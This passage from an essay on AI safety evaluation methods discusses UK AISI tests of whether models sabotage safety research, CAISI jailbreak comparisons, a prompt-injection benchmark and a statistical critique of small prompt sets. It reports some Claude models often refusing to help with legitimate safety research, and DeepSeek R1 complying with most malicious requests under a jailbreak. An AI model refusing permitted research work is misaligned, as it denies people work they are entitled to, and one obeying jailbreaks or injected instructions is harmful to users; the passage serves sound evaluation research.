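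Google DeepMind publishes only changes from the previous model, not the rates themselves. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.17 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on automated text safety, and Google DeepMind describes the two as similar. Readers can't judge that change without the starting rate, because a rise in violations from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the failures, while a rise from 30% to 31.17% would increase them by about 4%. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of −10.4% on its over-refusal test, which it describes as a set of borderline prompts, again without a starting rate. The *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for details of the method.

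### Government evaluators

Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Part of this difference may come from how the team chose its scenarios. To provoke unusual behaviour, the team drew on its earlier interactions with Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of the Opus 4.5 preview.

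Another language model ran each test by playing the user and simulating the results of the tested model's actions. After a refusal, this evaluator model could return to an earlier point and try a different approach, so one scenario could produce several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore measure outcomes in three ways: on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over branches. These measures can differ widely. If a model refuses half the time on every attempt, and the evaluator model stops at the first compliance or after three attempts, the refusal rate is 12.5% on the last branch, 33% as an average over branches and 50% on any branch. The any-branch figure equals the true probability here because the evaluator model tries again only after a refusal.

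The evaluator model, which had instructions to look for misalignment, also sometimes turned a harmless task into a questionable one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of helping students learn. When Souly and colleagues removed the instruction to look for misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

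UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in a later round with 297 scenarios. The institute had changed and expanded the scenarios since the first round, so the two rounds are not directly comparable. The scenarios also combine a limited number of research aims and methods, so they provide less information than 297 unrelated prompts would.

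In a September 2025 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Sampling error could not explain a gap that large, since even with 50 prompts per model the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points. The choice of jailbreak is a bigger concern, because a developer may have trained its models against that particular technique, which would make the comparison unfair.

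CAISI also helped the British institute, several developers and the security company Gray Swan build a benchmark of prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The builders kept 1,130 attacks that worked across many of the models they targeted. Anthropic notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable with the others because that model was one of the targets. The results include success rates by number of attempts, which for attacks on Opus 5 were 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen.

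### The position paper and the replies to it

Beyer and colleagues argue that noise at every stage of safety evaluation makes many published comparisons unreliable. In their simplest example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, before accounting for sampling or a different mix of prompts. They also calculate that key results from one leading developer's study would have been inconclusive if it had used only public datasets.

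The main argument for small prompt sets is that attacks need a lot of compute, and Beyer and colleagues make it themselves. A standard automated attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, so most universities can't run one on thousands of prompts. Fifty prompts can also be enough when an attack works nearly every time. This is a good argument for research on attacks but a weak one for ordinary refusal tests, which need only a reply and a judge's verdict for each rollout. Beyer and colleagues make the same point about over-refusal tests, where they think even small teams can use large samples.

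Another reason to keep an imperfect method is that evaluators can't compare new results with old ones if they change the temperature, the judge or K. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI get round this by rerunning their older models. Outside researchers can't do so once a company has withdrawn a model, but they can run a few available models under both the old and the new settings and report the difference. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for main results, though they recognise that researchers may settle for the subset.

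They also mention that machine learning has advanced despite flawed metrics. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers were criticising its standard measures. This is somewhat reassuring for a field looking for better methods over many years, but it doesn't help a developer decide this month whether a particular model refuses reliably enough to release.

The objection to greedy decoding applies more to academic work on attacks than to the newest evaluations. Knight and colleagues sampled their replies, and some current models no longer offer greedy decoding. Matching deployment now depends as much on the system prompt, thinking mode and safety filters as on the temperature. A bare model is easier for others to test, and many developers who build on an API start with one, but consumers use the full product. Anthropic reports results for both, which is the best practice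 described here, and reporting only one would have hidden the reversal between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
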